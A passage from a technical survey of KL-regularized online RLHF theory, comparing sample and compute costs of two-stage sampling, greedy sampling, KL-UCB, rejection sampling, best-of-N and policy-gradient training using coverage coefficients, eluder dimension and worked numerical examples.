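With the best possible coverage, two-stage sampling needs the fewest samples under both penalties. With poor coverage, KL-UCB needs far fewer samples than two-stage sampling. However, d multiplies 1/ε in KL-UCB's sample count, whereas D² only adds a fixed number of samples to two-stage sampling's. Greedy sampling needs fewer samples than KL-UCB under the strong penalty, but too many to be practical under the weak one.

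All three algorithms need some guarantee that a small error on past data implies a small error on the responses that matter next. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formalizes part of this requirement with a "sequential extrapolation coefficient", which measures how large the errors under each new policy can be, in total, when the errors on earlier data are small. The coefficient is small if either an eluder-type dimension is small or some single distribution covers every policy well, even if the learner doesn't know that distribution.

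*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves a polylogarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling with KL and other penalties, but it explicitly assumes that the features are well covered.

### Is the eluder dimension small for language models?

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that many reward models are linear layers on top of a pretrained language model. The usual argument that d is manageable starts from this design. If the language model's weights stay fixed, the reward is linear in its final hidden state, which is typically a vector of a few thousand numbers. In that case, d is about the length of the vector times a logarithm.

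Some experiments suggest that far fewer numbers carry useful information. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) averaged the last-layer hidden states over a response's tokens and reduced the result to 512 numbers by random projection. It used the linear version of U² as a bonus for responses unlike those already chosen. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, selecting responses this way made checking over 50% more efficient than selecting them at random, on four sets of mathematics and coding problems.

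The bonus also helped in training. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus was as likely to solve a problem in 80 attempts as the same model trained without it was in 256. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the same kind of bonus with only 256 dimensions.

These results show that a few hundred directions can usefully distinguish responses, but not that rewards are linear in those directions. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has to assume this linearity to prove its guarantee for a similar bonus. Tuyls and colleagues compute the bonus separately for each prompt, from a single group of responses. Their bonus therefore measures variety within that group, whereas the eluder dimension measures how much ratings on all earlier prompts reveal about the next one.

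Unfamiliar feature directions are a further problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* models a learned reward that is correct within a small subspace of the features and can be wrong outside it. Unless the irrelevant directions are known in advance, d has to include all of them, and KL-UCB gives its largest bonuses to the most unfamiliar responses. Suppose that unfamiliar responses have a total reference probability of 1%, an estimated reward of 0 and a bonus of 1, while all others have an estimated reward of 0.5 and almost no bonus. At η = 10, KL-UCB would produce unfamiliar responses about 60% of the time until their bonuses fell.

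The linear argument also fails if training changes the whole network. Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU neuron can be exponentially larger than the number of features. A ReLU neuron is a basic unit of neural networks that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. For example, a neuron may respond only to inputs within 60 degrees of a preferred direction. In 512 dimensions, more than 10^30 directions are at least 60 degrees apart, and testing one of them gives no information about a neuron that prefers another. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) shows that a class of such neurons can require a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension before regret grows more slowly than T.

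Such examples are worst cases, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* points out that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic. In its example of a single ReLU neuron, a different algorithm avoids the exponential growth. This is a reason to look for a better measure of difficulty, but it doesn't make the KL-UCB bound smaller.

Even if rewards are linear in fixed features, the bound may not explain how quickly real models learn. Zhao and colleagues motivate their work by observing that large models improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. With m features, d and log N are both at least about m, so the bound is at least about ηm². For η = 10 and T = 50,000 samples, this is below the trivial bound of T only if m is less than about 70. With the 512 dimensions Tuyls and colleagues use, ηm² is about 2.6 million.

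## How many responses does the learner effectively choose among?

A learner that treats 10^500 possible responses as unrelated gets no useful guarantee, with or without a KL penalty. The number it effectively chooses among can be much smaller, because the reference policy gives most responses almost no probability and because a reward class can treat many responses alike. For text, the reference policy reduces the number a great deal but still leaves far too many responses to count, so a useful guarantee has to rely on the reward class.

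### K unrelated responses

For a single prompt and K responses with nothing in common, Ji and colleagues worked out how the regularized regret depends on K. Up to logarithmic factors, the best rate any algorithm can guarantee is

- ηK log T when η is below √(T/K)
- √(KT) when η is above √(T/K)

KL-UCB achieves both rates. Zhao and colleagues' general bound for this algorithm becomes ηK² log² T here, because the eluder dimension and log N are both proportional to K. Ji and colleagues remove one factor of K by giving each response its own average and bonus.

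The condition on η also implies that the fast rate begins after about η²K rounds, or 100,000 rounds when K = 1,000 and η = 10. After a billion rounds, √(KT) is a million, while the lower bound for the fast rate, ηK log(T/(η²K)), is about 92,000.

The lower bound requires a problem in which K matters even under a strong penalty. Ji and colleagues use a uniform reference policy and give half of the responses a known reward of 1/2. Each of the other responses has an unknown reward of either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ, independently of the rest. The usual hard example, with one slightly better response, doesn't work because missing that response adds very little regret under a strong penalty.

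Under a strong penalty, every response keeps a probability of about 1/K, so getting one of these rewards wrong adds about ηΔ²/K to the regret per round, and the regret from separate mistakes adds up. After t rounds, a typical response has been tried t/K times, which is too few to detect a Δ of √(K/t). The learner is then wrong about a constant fraction of the K/2 unknown rewards, and its regret in that round is about ηΔ² = ηK/t. Summing this from round η²K, where Δ equals 1/η, to round T gives ηK log(T/(η²K)).

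This sum uses a different Δ in each round, but the rewards in a real problem stay fixed. Ji and colleagues solve this by drawing each unknown reward from a continuous range. The range then contains pairs of values that the learner can't yet tell apart, however many times it has tried a response.

The waiting time of η²K rounds fits the simulations, in which the growth of regret slowed more for smaller η. The simulations used four responses, with rewards of 2Δ, Δ, 0 and 0, so the waiting time is 100 rounds for η = 5, 1,600 for η = 20, 40,000 for η = 100 and a million for η = 500. A million rounds is the full length of the simulation.

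With 10^500 responses, the fast rate never begins in practice. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, and half of the responses have a reward of 0.5, a quarter have 1 and a quarter have 0, with no pattern to which responses get which reward. At η = 10, the Gibbs policy has a J of 0.86. After a million rounds, the learner has no information about almost all of the responses, so its J can't exceed about 0.5, and it loses about 0.36 in every round.

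Because of the KL penalty, it doesn't help the learner to repeat the good responses it has found. A policy that chooses only among a million of the 10^500 responses has a KL divergence of about 1,137 from the reference policy, which gives a penalty of about 114. Without the penalty, this problem would be easy, because the learner could try a few responses and keep giving one that scored 1. The penalty therefore doesn't remove the dependence on K, and in this problem it makes a large K harder to deal with.

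### An uneven reference policy

The lower bound assumes a uniform reference policy, but a language model's probabilities are extremely uneven. Ji and colleagues don't consider this case. The bound below is derived from their proof, with one change to the algorithm, and is not a published theorem.

Split the responses into a set S, the head, and a tail with total reference probability q. The learner runs KL-UCB on the head and always treats the reward of every tail response as 1, whatever the ratings are. Its estimates are then never too low, so the regret is at most η times the sum over rounds of the average squared error under the learner's own policy. This sum has two parts:

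1. In the head, the squared errors for each response add up to about log T, as before, so the whole head contributes about |S| log T.
2. In the tail, the squared error is at most 1. A Gibbs policy gives the tail at most e^η times its reference probability, so over T rounds the tail contributes at most T e^η q.

Up to logarithmic factors, this gives

regret ≲ η (|S| log T + T e^η q)

K no longer appears, even in the omitted factors, because the learner needs reliable estimates only for the head.

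Suppose 1,000 responses make up the head, the tail has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and T = 10⁶. At η = 5, the head contributes about 13,800 to the bracket and the tail contributes 0.15. The tail's contribution rises to 22 at η = 10 and about 3,300 at η = 15. At η = 20 it is 485,000, and the bound is worse than the trivial bound of T. The tail matters when the penalty is weak (large η) because the policy can then give an unlikely response a high probability if its estimated reward is high.

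The constants in the proof by Ji and colleagues are large enough that, with a 5% chance of failure, the bound for η = 5 falls below T only after about 180 million rounds. The example is therefore more useful for showing which quantities affect the regret than for predicting the regret of a real training run.

We can choose the head to minimize the bound. A response adds log T to the bracket if it is in the head and T e^η π_ref(a) if it is in the tail, so it belongs in the head only if π_ref(a) is above log T / (T e^η). For η = 5 and T = 10⁶, this threshold is about 10⁻⁷.

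The bracket then depends more on how quickly the probabilities fall than on how many responses there are. If there are infinitely many responses and each is half as likely as the one before, the best head has 23 responses and the bracket is about 335. If the probability of the k-th response is instead proportional to 1/k², the best head has about 2,600 responses and the bracket is about 71,000. In this second case the bracket also grows roughly as √T, so this argument no longer gives a logarithmic bound.

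In the extreme case, the reference policy gives the tail zero probability, and the usual penalty rules the tail out completely. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the forward KL penalty, therefore define the effective set of actions as the responses that the reference policy can produce. A language model gives every token some probability, so strictly speaking this definition excludes nothing. It would exclude many responses if the reference policy used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only enough of the most likely tokens to reach a set total probability, such as 90%.

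### Counting typical texts

Entropy estimates the size of the head of a language model's response distribution. The entropy of a policy is the average of −log π(a) over its own responses. A uniform choice among M responses has entropy log M, so a policy with entropy H is about as varied as a uniform choice among e^H responses. The entropies of successive tokens add up, so at 0.5 nats per token (the unit for natural logarithms), a 100-token response has an entropy of 50 nats, which corresponds to e^50 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ typical responses.

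Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this for several models. They report the branching factor, e raised to the entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. The table converts some of their values. MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, which the models answered after writing out their reasoning.

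| Model and task | Branching factor | Nats per token | Typical 100-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MMLU-STEM | 1.23 | 0.21 | 10⁹ |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MMLU-STEM | 1.28 | 0.25 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Model after supervised fine-tuning, stories | 2.35 | 0.85 | 10³⁷ |
| The same model before fine-tuning, stories | 4.05 | 1.40 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The figure of 0.5 nats is therefore reasonable, but the actual value depends heavily on the task. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually produces the reference policy, reduces the number of typical texts in the story-writing example by a factor of more than 10²³. All of these values come from nucleus sampling at 90%, and the MMLU-STEM values also use a lower sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens. The entropy of the full distributions is therefore higher.

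Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer. But total entropy still grows with every token. The DeepSeek model has the lowest branching factor in the table, 1.23, but it writes long chains of reasoning. At that branching factor, 1,000 tokens correspond to about 10⁹⁰ typical texts.

These numbers are tiny compared with 10^500. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows more generally that a long text from a language model almost always belongs to a "typical set", which is a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts of that length. But the head-and-tail bound needs a much smaller set. At 50 nats, a typical response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², far below the threshold of 10⁻⁷, so nearly every response the model gives is in the tail.

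For η = 5 and T = 10⁶, ignoring constants, the bound is below T only if the head has fewer than about 14,500 responses. That is the number of typical texts of about 19 tokens at 0.5 nats per token, or about 39 tokens at the 0.25 nats per token of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Counting responses could therefore work for short answers to a single prompt. With many prompts, S has to contain every pair of a prompt and a typical response, so 1,000 prompts allow only 14 responses each.

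The estimate of e^50 is also too low for this purpose, because a tail probability of 10⁻⁹ requires the head to include responses much less likely than average. If the log-probability of a response is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 5, the head has to extend six standard deviations below the mean of −50, to responses with a probability of e^(−80).

### The total probability of good responses

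Many of the 5 × 10²¹ typical responses differ only in wording. If the reward depends only on whether a response is correct, the best policy can be described with a single number, the share p of reference responses that are correct.

Let correct responses have a reward of 1 and all others 0. The Gibbs policy multiplies the probability of each correct response by e^η before normalizing, so it succeeds with probability

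p e^η / (1 − p + p e^η)

This is the same as multiplying the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^η, so the best policy succeeds half the time when η = log((1 − p)/p). It multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, its success rate divided by p. This factor is the single-policy coverage coefficient C\*, which equals 1/(2p) when the success rate is one half.

| p | η for 50% success | C\* | η for 95% success | C\* |
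|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 5 | 5.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 500 | 9.9 | 950 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 500,000 | 16.8 | 950,000 |

The number of correct responses doesn't appear in any of these formulas, so they give the same result whether p belongs to one correct response or is shared among a billion.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives a similar formula for GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the previous policy has success rate s, the best policy for the next update multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by exp(η/√(s(1 − s))). This formula omits the limit GRPO normally places on step size. When s is 0.001, the exponent is about 32η, so an η of 0.22 is enough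 to reach 50% success in the first update. Without dividing by the standard deviation, η would have to be 6.9.

GRPO therefore greatly weakens the penalty on prompts that the model rarely solves. Mroueh proves that if repeated updates converge, the final success rate is higher than the reference policy's, as long as p is not zero. If p is zero, the odds of success stay at zero however large η is.

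### When 1/p replaces the number of responses

These formulas describe the best policy, not how hard it is to learn. *Bandits with many optimal arms* (de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues, 2021) shows that the regret of learning also depends on p in bandits with no penalty. The paper allows infinitely many actions, of which a share p is optimal and the rest are worse by at least Δ. Any algorithm has regret at least of order log T/(pΔ), and the paper gives an algorithm whose regret is within a factor of log(1/Δ) of this bound.

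*Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the gap can be arbitrarily small, the rate is (1 − p)√(T/p), up to logarithmic factors. This is the usual √(KT) with 1/p in place of K, and the factor 1 − p reduces it further when most actions are optimal. The algorithm draws about log(2T)/p actions at random and runs a standard bandit algorithm on only those. For p = 0.001 and T = 10⁶, it keeps about 14,500 actions, and the chance that none of them is optimal is one in two million. Leaving out logarithms, the regret is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round, however many actions there are.

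The learner has to know p in advance to choose its sample size. If it assumes that 1% of actions are optimal, it keeps about 1,400, but if the true share is 0.01%, there is an 87% chance that none of those it kept is optimal. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* proves that any algorithm that is near-optimal for one value of p is worse than necessary for a smaller value, by a factor of the square root of the ratio between the two, which is 10 in this example. A language model's success rate also varies from prompt to prompt, so no single guess at p would suit every prompt.

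The KL penalty rules out this shortcut. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among e^50 responses. Restricting it to a sample of 14,500 of them gives a KL divergence of about 40. At η = 10, the penalty is then about 4 per round, while the reward is at most 1. To do well on the regularized objective, the learner has to spread its probability over a large part of the correct responses, so it has to recognize correct responses it has never tried.

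A high p or a low C\* can't replace K, the number of responses, unless the reward class connects the responses. Ji, Di and colleagues show that when responses are unrelated, learning from reference data alone requires a number of samples proportional to K times C\*, up to logarithmic factors. Under a weak penalty, this is true even when a third of the responses are optimal and C\* is only about 3.

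### Comparing the candidates

An example shows how the measures of effective size compare. A mathematics question has 1,000 possible final answers, one of which is correct. The reference policy produces about e^50 different responses in total and gives each answer with probability 0.001. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the learner's reward class reflects this, with N = 1,000 candidates, one for each answer that could be correct. With η = 6.9, the best policy succeeds half the time.

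| Measure | Value | Result that uses it | What else the result needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the head, \|S\| | 5 × 10²¹ | The head-and-tail bound, from the proof of Ji and colleagues | A very small tail |
| 1/p | 1,000 | *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* | No penalty, and a known p |
| C\* | 500 | Lower bound of Zhao, Ji and colleagues for reference data | A factor of log N |
| Eluder dimension, d | 1,000, times a logarithm at most | KL-UCB bound of Zhao and colleagues | A factor of log N |
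| log N | 6.9 | Greedy sampling bound of Wang and colleagues | A factor of e^(2η), about a million |

|S| is by far the largest because the head-and-tail bound treats every wording as a separate response and needs reliable estimates for all of them. The algorithm behind the 1/p rate also treats responses as unrelated, but it only has to find one good response. The eluder dimension counts answers instead of wordings. The learner may have to rule out the 1,000 answers one at a time, but a single rating settles the question for every response with the same answer.

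In this example, any two candidate reward functions differ on exactly two answers, which have a total reference probability of 0.002. The data coverage coefficient D² is therefore 1/0.002 = 500 for every response, the same as C\*. The upper bound of Zhao, Ji and colleagues contains the average of D² under the best policy, so here it has the same form as their lower bound, η × 500 × log N / ε.

The bound that uses log N also contains e^(2η), so it can be large even though log N is only 6.9, much smaller than the other values. When the best policy succeeds half the time, e^η equals (1 − p)/p, so e^(2η) is about 1/p². Greedy sampling needs no coverage assumption, but its bound is still large when correct responses are rare, because η must be large for the best policy to give those responses often.

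The factor of 1/p² is larger than necessary here. Wang and colleagues get e^(2η) by allowing the normalizing sums of two Gibbs policies to differ by a factor of e^η. In this example, all 1,000 candidates have the same normalizing sum, and no response is more than e^η = 999 times as likely under one of the policies in the proof as under another. Their argument then gives a factor of about 1/p.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factors in their bounds for greedy sampling are necessary. In this example, any algorithm must incur some regret of order 1/p. Even if ratings contain no errors, each response tests only one answer, so the learner needs about 500 tries on average to find the correct one. During the search, its J is close to 0, compared with 0.10 for the best policy, so it loses about 50 in total. The value of log N, 6.9, is the amount of information needed to identify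 the correct answer. It doesn't indicate how long the search takes, because a wrong answer provides almost none of that information.

Grouping the responses by their final answers reduces the problem from 5 × 10²¹ options to 1,000, but only for one question. If there are 10,000 such questions and knowing the correct answer to one doesn't help find the others, the learner has to repeat the search for each, which takes about five million ratings in total. The reward class then has 1,000^10,000 candidates, and log N is about 69,000.

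The number of questions no longer matters if the 1,000 candidates are solution methods that apply to every question. Suppose one method is always right and no two methods give the same answer to any question. Each rating then tests one method for all the questions at once, so about 500 ratings are enough in total.

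## What does it cost to sample from the policies these algorithms use?

The regret bounds account for the number of ratings but not the computation needed to draw responses from each new Gibbs policy. This computation depends on coverage even when the number of ratings doesn't. A learner that filters the reference model's responses needs C\* draws, on average, for each response from the best policy. Training the model's weights can avoid the need for this many draws per response, but the learner still has to find good responses before it can reinforce them.

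### What the planning oracle leaves out

The 2024 theorems of Zhao and colleagues assume a "policy improvement oracle", a procedure that returns the Gibbs policy for any reward function. Xiong and colleagues used the same definition earlier and explicitly set aside the computational difficulties. Two-stage sampling calls the oracle twice, while KL-UCB and greedy sampling call it in every round.

In the formula for the Gibbs policy, the numerator π_ref(a) exp(η r̂(a)) is easy to compute for any one response, but Z is a sum over all 10^500 of them. A language model also has to choose its first token before it knows how the response will end. Xie and colleagues give the token-level form of the policy. When the reward arrives only at the end, it amounts to

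probability of the next token ∝ its reference probability × E_ref[exp(η r̂) | text so far and that token]

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. Suppose that 0.1% of completions are correct after one candidate token and 0.3% after another, with a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest. At η = 6.9, the two expectations are about 2.0 and 4.0, so the policy should favour the second token by a factor of two. Detecting this difference takes thousands of sampled completions, and the next token poses the same problem.

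A developer could train a second network to predict these expectations. But *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that a small mean squared error isn't enough for long responses, because the errors can fall on partial responses that are common under the Gibbs policy but rare under the reference policy. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the running time of any method that samples next tokens from the base model and scores partial responses grows exponentially with the length of the response, with or without an approximate reward model.

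### Rejection sampling

Zhao and colleagues suggest rejection sampling as one way to approximate the oracle. It needs neither Z nor token-level values:

1. Draw a response a from the reference policy.
2. Keep it with probability exp(η r̂(a)) / e^η. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The chance of drawing and keeping a is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(η r̂(a)), so the kept responses follow the Gibbs policy exactly. Summed over all responses, this chance is Z/e^η, so it takes e^η/Z draws on average to keep one response. If the estimated rewards are correct and some response has a reward of 1, this average equals C\*, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference. In the mathematics example, the average is 4.2 draws at η = 2 and 19.3 at η = 10.

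In the pass/fail example with a success rate of 0.001 and η = 6.9, the sampler needs about 500 draws for each response it returns. Out of 1,000 draws, about one is correct, and the sampler always keeps it. It keeps each of the other 999 with probability 0.001, which adds about one wrong response. About half of the responses it returns are therefore correct. A training run with 50,000 rounds would need about 25 million draws, each scored by the reward model, but only 50,000 ratings.

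A poor reward estimate can make sampling take many more draws. Suppose r̂ wrongly gives a reward of 1 to a response that has probability one in a million under the reference policy, and 0 to everything else. At η = 20, the sampler needs about a million draws per response, even if the true best policy is close to the reference.

### Coverage as a computational requirement

In general, no algorithm that depends on sampling can avoid this sampling requirement. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the ratings an algorithm collects separately from the responses it draws from a model. They assume rewards are linear in d features, but the algorithm learns a response's features only by drawing that response. Their lower bound holds even when the algorithm can draw from the Gibbs policy for any reward function in the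 class, with each draw counting as one.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and d is at least η³. Unless the algorithm rates at least an eighth of all possible responses, it then needs on the order of

min(C\*, e^(η/2))

draws on the hardest problems. The proof uses one prompt and one hidden response with a high reward. The algorithm can draw from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C\* draws. It can also guess reward functions and sample from their Gibbs policies, but the hidden response stays unlikely unless the guess is close to the truth, and the number of guesses grows exponentially with d.

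KL-UCB needs few ratings on such a problem because its oracle does the search, and the oracle's computation is not counted. An algorithm can therefore learn from few ratings without good coverage, but it needs good coverage to do so with little computation. The bound does not apply to a learner with another source of responses, such as solutions written by people.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation is polynomial in C\* and the other quantities. It has two phases:

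1. Draw many pairs of responses from the reference policy, and request ratings only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs don't cover. The number of rated pairs stays bounded however many the algorithm draws.
2. In each round, fit a reward function, ignore its estimates in directions that the first phase didn't cover, and use rejection sampling to draw a response from the resulting Gibbs policy. Then collect a rating and repeat.

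In the directions that remain, the reward errors are at most about 1/η, the same accuracy that the first batch provides in two-stage sampling. The density ratio therefore stays within a constant factor of C\* for most prompts, even while the estimates are wrong. For ε below 1/η, the algorithm needs about ηd²/ε ratings, which is a fast rate and contains no coverage coefficient. The number of draws is about C\*η² times the square of the number of ratings.

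With d = 10, η = 6.9, C\* = 500 and ε = 0.01, that comes to 69,000 ratings and about 10^14 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is polynomial but impractical, and the algorithm also requires the value of C\* in advance. The finished policy is the reference model with a filter, so each response still takes on the order of C\* draws.

### Exploring token by token

If a response needs 100 correct choices in a row and the reference policy makes each one with probability 1/2, it produces a correct response about once in 2^100 attempts. A learner that can check each choice before moving on needs about two attempts per choice, or 200 in total.

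Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can get a similar saving using only ratings of complete responses. Their second algorithm restarts generation from chosen partial responses and learns the values of tokens from the last position back to the first. Its computation depends on token-level coverage, the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a next token to the reference policy's. This ratio can be 2 when C\* is 2^100.

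The saving is smaller under a typical KL penalty, because C\* is at most e^η and so can reach 2^100 only if η is at least 69.

The token-level result also requires the stronger assumption that the best policy has a linear form at every token. Linear rewards don't guarantee this, because the next-token probabilities depend on the logarithm of an average over completions, which need not be linear. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and its polynomial bounds are considerably worse than those for SpannerSampling.

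### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. In the pass/fail example with a perfect checker, 1,000 draws include a correct response about 63% of the time, and 6,900 draws do so 99.9% of the time. Coverage determines how many draws are needed here too, because N has to be several times 1/p, where p is the success rate.

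With an imperfect reward model, a larger N can make the result worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this for a reward model with mean squared error ε² on reference responses. They measure the shortfall in plain reward against a comparison policy π with average density ratio C^π. Up to constants and logarithms, it is at most

C^π / N + √(Nε²)

The first term is the loss from having too few candidates, and the second comes from reward errors. Best-of-N raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most N, so its own average density ratio is at most N. The same inequality that underlies χPO then bounds its average error by √(Nε²).

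For C^π = 100 and ε² = 10⁻⁶, the two terms are:

| N | Too few candidates | Reward errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2,200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

The second term reflects a real risk. Suppose N = 10,000 and bad responses with a total probability of 1 in 10,000 have estimated rewards that are too high by 0.1. They add only 10⁻⁶ to the mean squared error, but the N candidates will include at least one of them about 63% of the time. If a bad response has the highest estimated reward, best-of-N returns it.

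Even with the best choice of N, the bound is about 0.1 in this example. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general as ε shrinks, whereas the best rate for any algorithm is √(C^π ε²), or 0.01 here. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that rate by sampling from the best policy under a χ² penalty instead of a KL penalty. It uses rejection sampling, discarding responses whose estimated reward r̂ is below a threshold λ and keeping the others with probability proportional to r̂ − λ. It needs about 10,000 draws in the example. For a fixed penalty strength, further draws don't weaken its guarantee.

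The average number of draws in rejection sampling always equals the target policy's largest density ratio. Huang, Block and colleagues also point out that rejection sampling takes less compute under the χ² penalty, which limits density ratios more tightly than KL does. But in the pass/fail example, a χ² policy that succeeds half the time still has a ratio of 500, so it needs as many draws as the KL policy.

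Experiments with the small language model Phi-3-Mini compared best-of-N at N = 8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers tuned its penalty strength but kept N fixed. They expected the two methods to perform similarly on tasks with right and wrong answers, where the best policy raises the probability of all correct responses by the same factor and best-of-N is near-optimal.

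### Does gradient training avoid the cost?

A trained model stores the new policy in its weights, so it doesn't need 500 attempts to give one response. But gradient training also depends on samples. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. With pass/fail rewards, a batch with no correct responses gives a gradient of zero.

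The lower bound of Foster and colleagues covers this kind of training, since it holds even when the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class. They prove a further limit for algorithms that request ratings only for responses from such policies, as DPO with an exploration bonus does. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, none of these algorithms can guarantee both a polynomial number of ratings and a running time polynomial in d and e^η. The proof uses a problem in which every policy gives almost all its probability to one useless response unless its parameters nearly solve a difficult logic puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle by filtering the reference policy's responses, which lets it explore with policies outside the class.

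*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simpler model in which each prompt has exactly one correct response and the features separate correct from incorrect tokens by a margin γ. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a variant of policy gradient reaches an error of ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² ratings, which is near-optimal. When α is larger than ε, the 1/α term less than doubles the number of ratings.

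The average error over all prompts also includes prompts on which the base model almost never succeeds. In the worst case, improving on these prompts takes on the order of k^n ratings, where k is the vocabulary size and n is the response length. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 10^500 again. If a grader can check every partial response, the number falls to about nk (ignoring the factor of 1/γ²), or ten million. Such a grader is hard to provide for open-ended text, where many different continuations may be good.

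A model can also lose coverage during training, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. In their example, the base model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6, so best-of-N succeeds with a few draws. But REINFORCE, even with exact gradients, needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to get within ε of the highest reward.

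This happens because REINFORCE reinforces common responses faster than rare ones. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6, and twenty responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.74. The gradient for each response's logit is its probability times its advantage over this average. This is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the second. After normalization, the probability of the best response falls even though the average reward rises. The fall is temporary here, but in the problem that Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct, it continues until the best response is exponentially rare and its gradient almost vanishes.

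A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. Getting within ε of the highest plain reward requires 1/η to be of order ε, and a penalty that weak only pulls the policy back after the collapse. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out efficient training on the regularized objective with a fixed, strong penalty, and the same work proves that gradient ascent handles that case well for linear rewards. However, the proof bounds two density ratios by e^(4ηB) and e^(8ηB), where B is an upper bound on the differences in reward. These bounds are about 55 and 3,000 for ηB = 1, but more than 10^17 and 10^34 for ηB = 10.

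Huang, Jiang and colleagues avoid the large exponents by training in stages with a strong penalty, using each stage's policy as the reference for the next. If every stage is solved exactly, t stages with inverse penalty η give the same policy as one stage with inverse penalty tη. In the pass/fail example, seven stages with η = 1 multiply the odds of success by e⁷ ≈ 1,097, so the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 52%. No stage raises a response's probability by more than a factor of e ≈ 2.7.

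The first stage still needs about 1,000 draws to find one correct response, but by the seventh stage the model finds one in about 3.5 draws. Most of the extra sampling caused by poor coverage therefore happens at the start of training instead of being repeated for every response. For a simplified version of PPO with these resets, the number of samples grows in proportion to the base model's coverage coefficient (the average of 1/p over prompts) and as 1/ε³. The proof assumes fixed features and requires each stage to be accurate enough that errors don't build up.

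Moving the reference also weakens the original penalty. Xiong and colleagues note that the rewards eventually dominate the final policy, even though no single step moves it far. A developer who wants the Gibbs policy for η = 7 would have to stop after the seventh stage.

### Computing an exploration bonus

KL-UCB also has to compute its uncertainty bonus. Zhao and colleagues define it using a maximum over pairs of reward functions, which is hard to compute for a neural network. With linear rewards, a simple upper bound is √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where Σ is now the sum of φφᵀ over past data plus a small constant matrix. The hidden-state bonus of Tuyls and colleagues is of this kind, and they took the idea partly from Foster and colleagues.

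Other methods use measures of novelty that take less compute. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertain policies, for unfamiliar outcomes and for responses whose embeddings differ from those of other responses. It also lists random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the outputs of another with fixed random weights and treats a large prediction error as a sign of novelty. Adding such a bonus to the rewards of sampled responses can reinforce an unusual response once the model has produced it, but does not help the model produce the first one.

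Adding a bonus to the reward can also harm the model. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) added a random-network bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The responses became more diverse, but the trained model did worse than the base model on general knowledge benchmarks. The paper proposes training a separate explorer with the bonus and training the main model only on the explorer's successful responses. This keeps the bonus out of the main model's training but requires training a second policy.

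*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, and gave it a bonus of 0.1 when an attempt retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The model improved less than it did without the bonus. This is weak evidence against bonuses, because a memory conflict on the shared cluster stopped the run after 700 of 1,000 steps, and the base model was already trying 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem.

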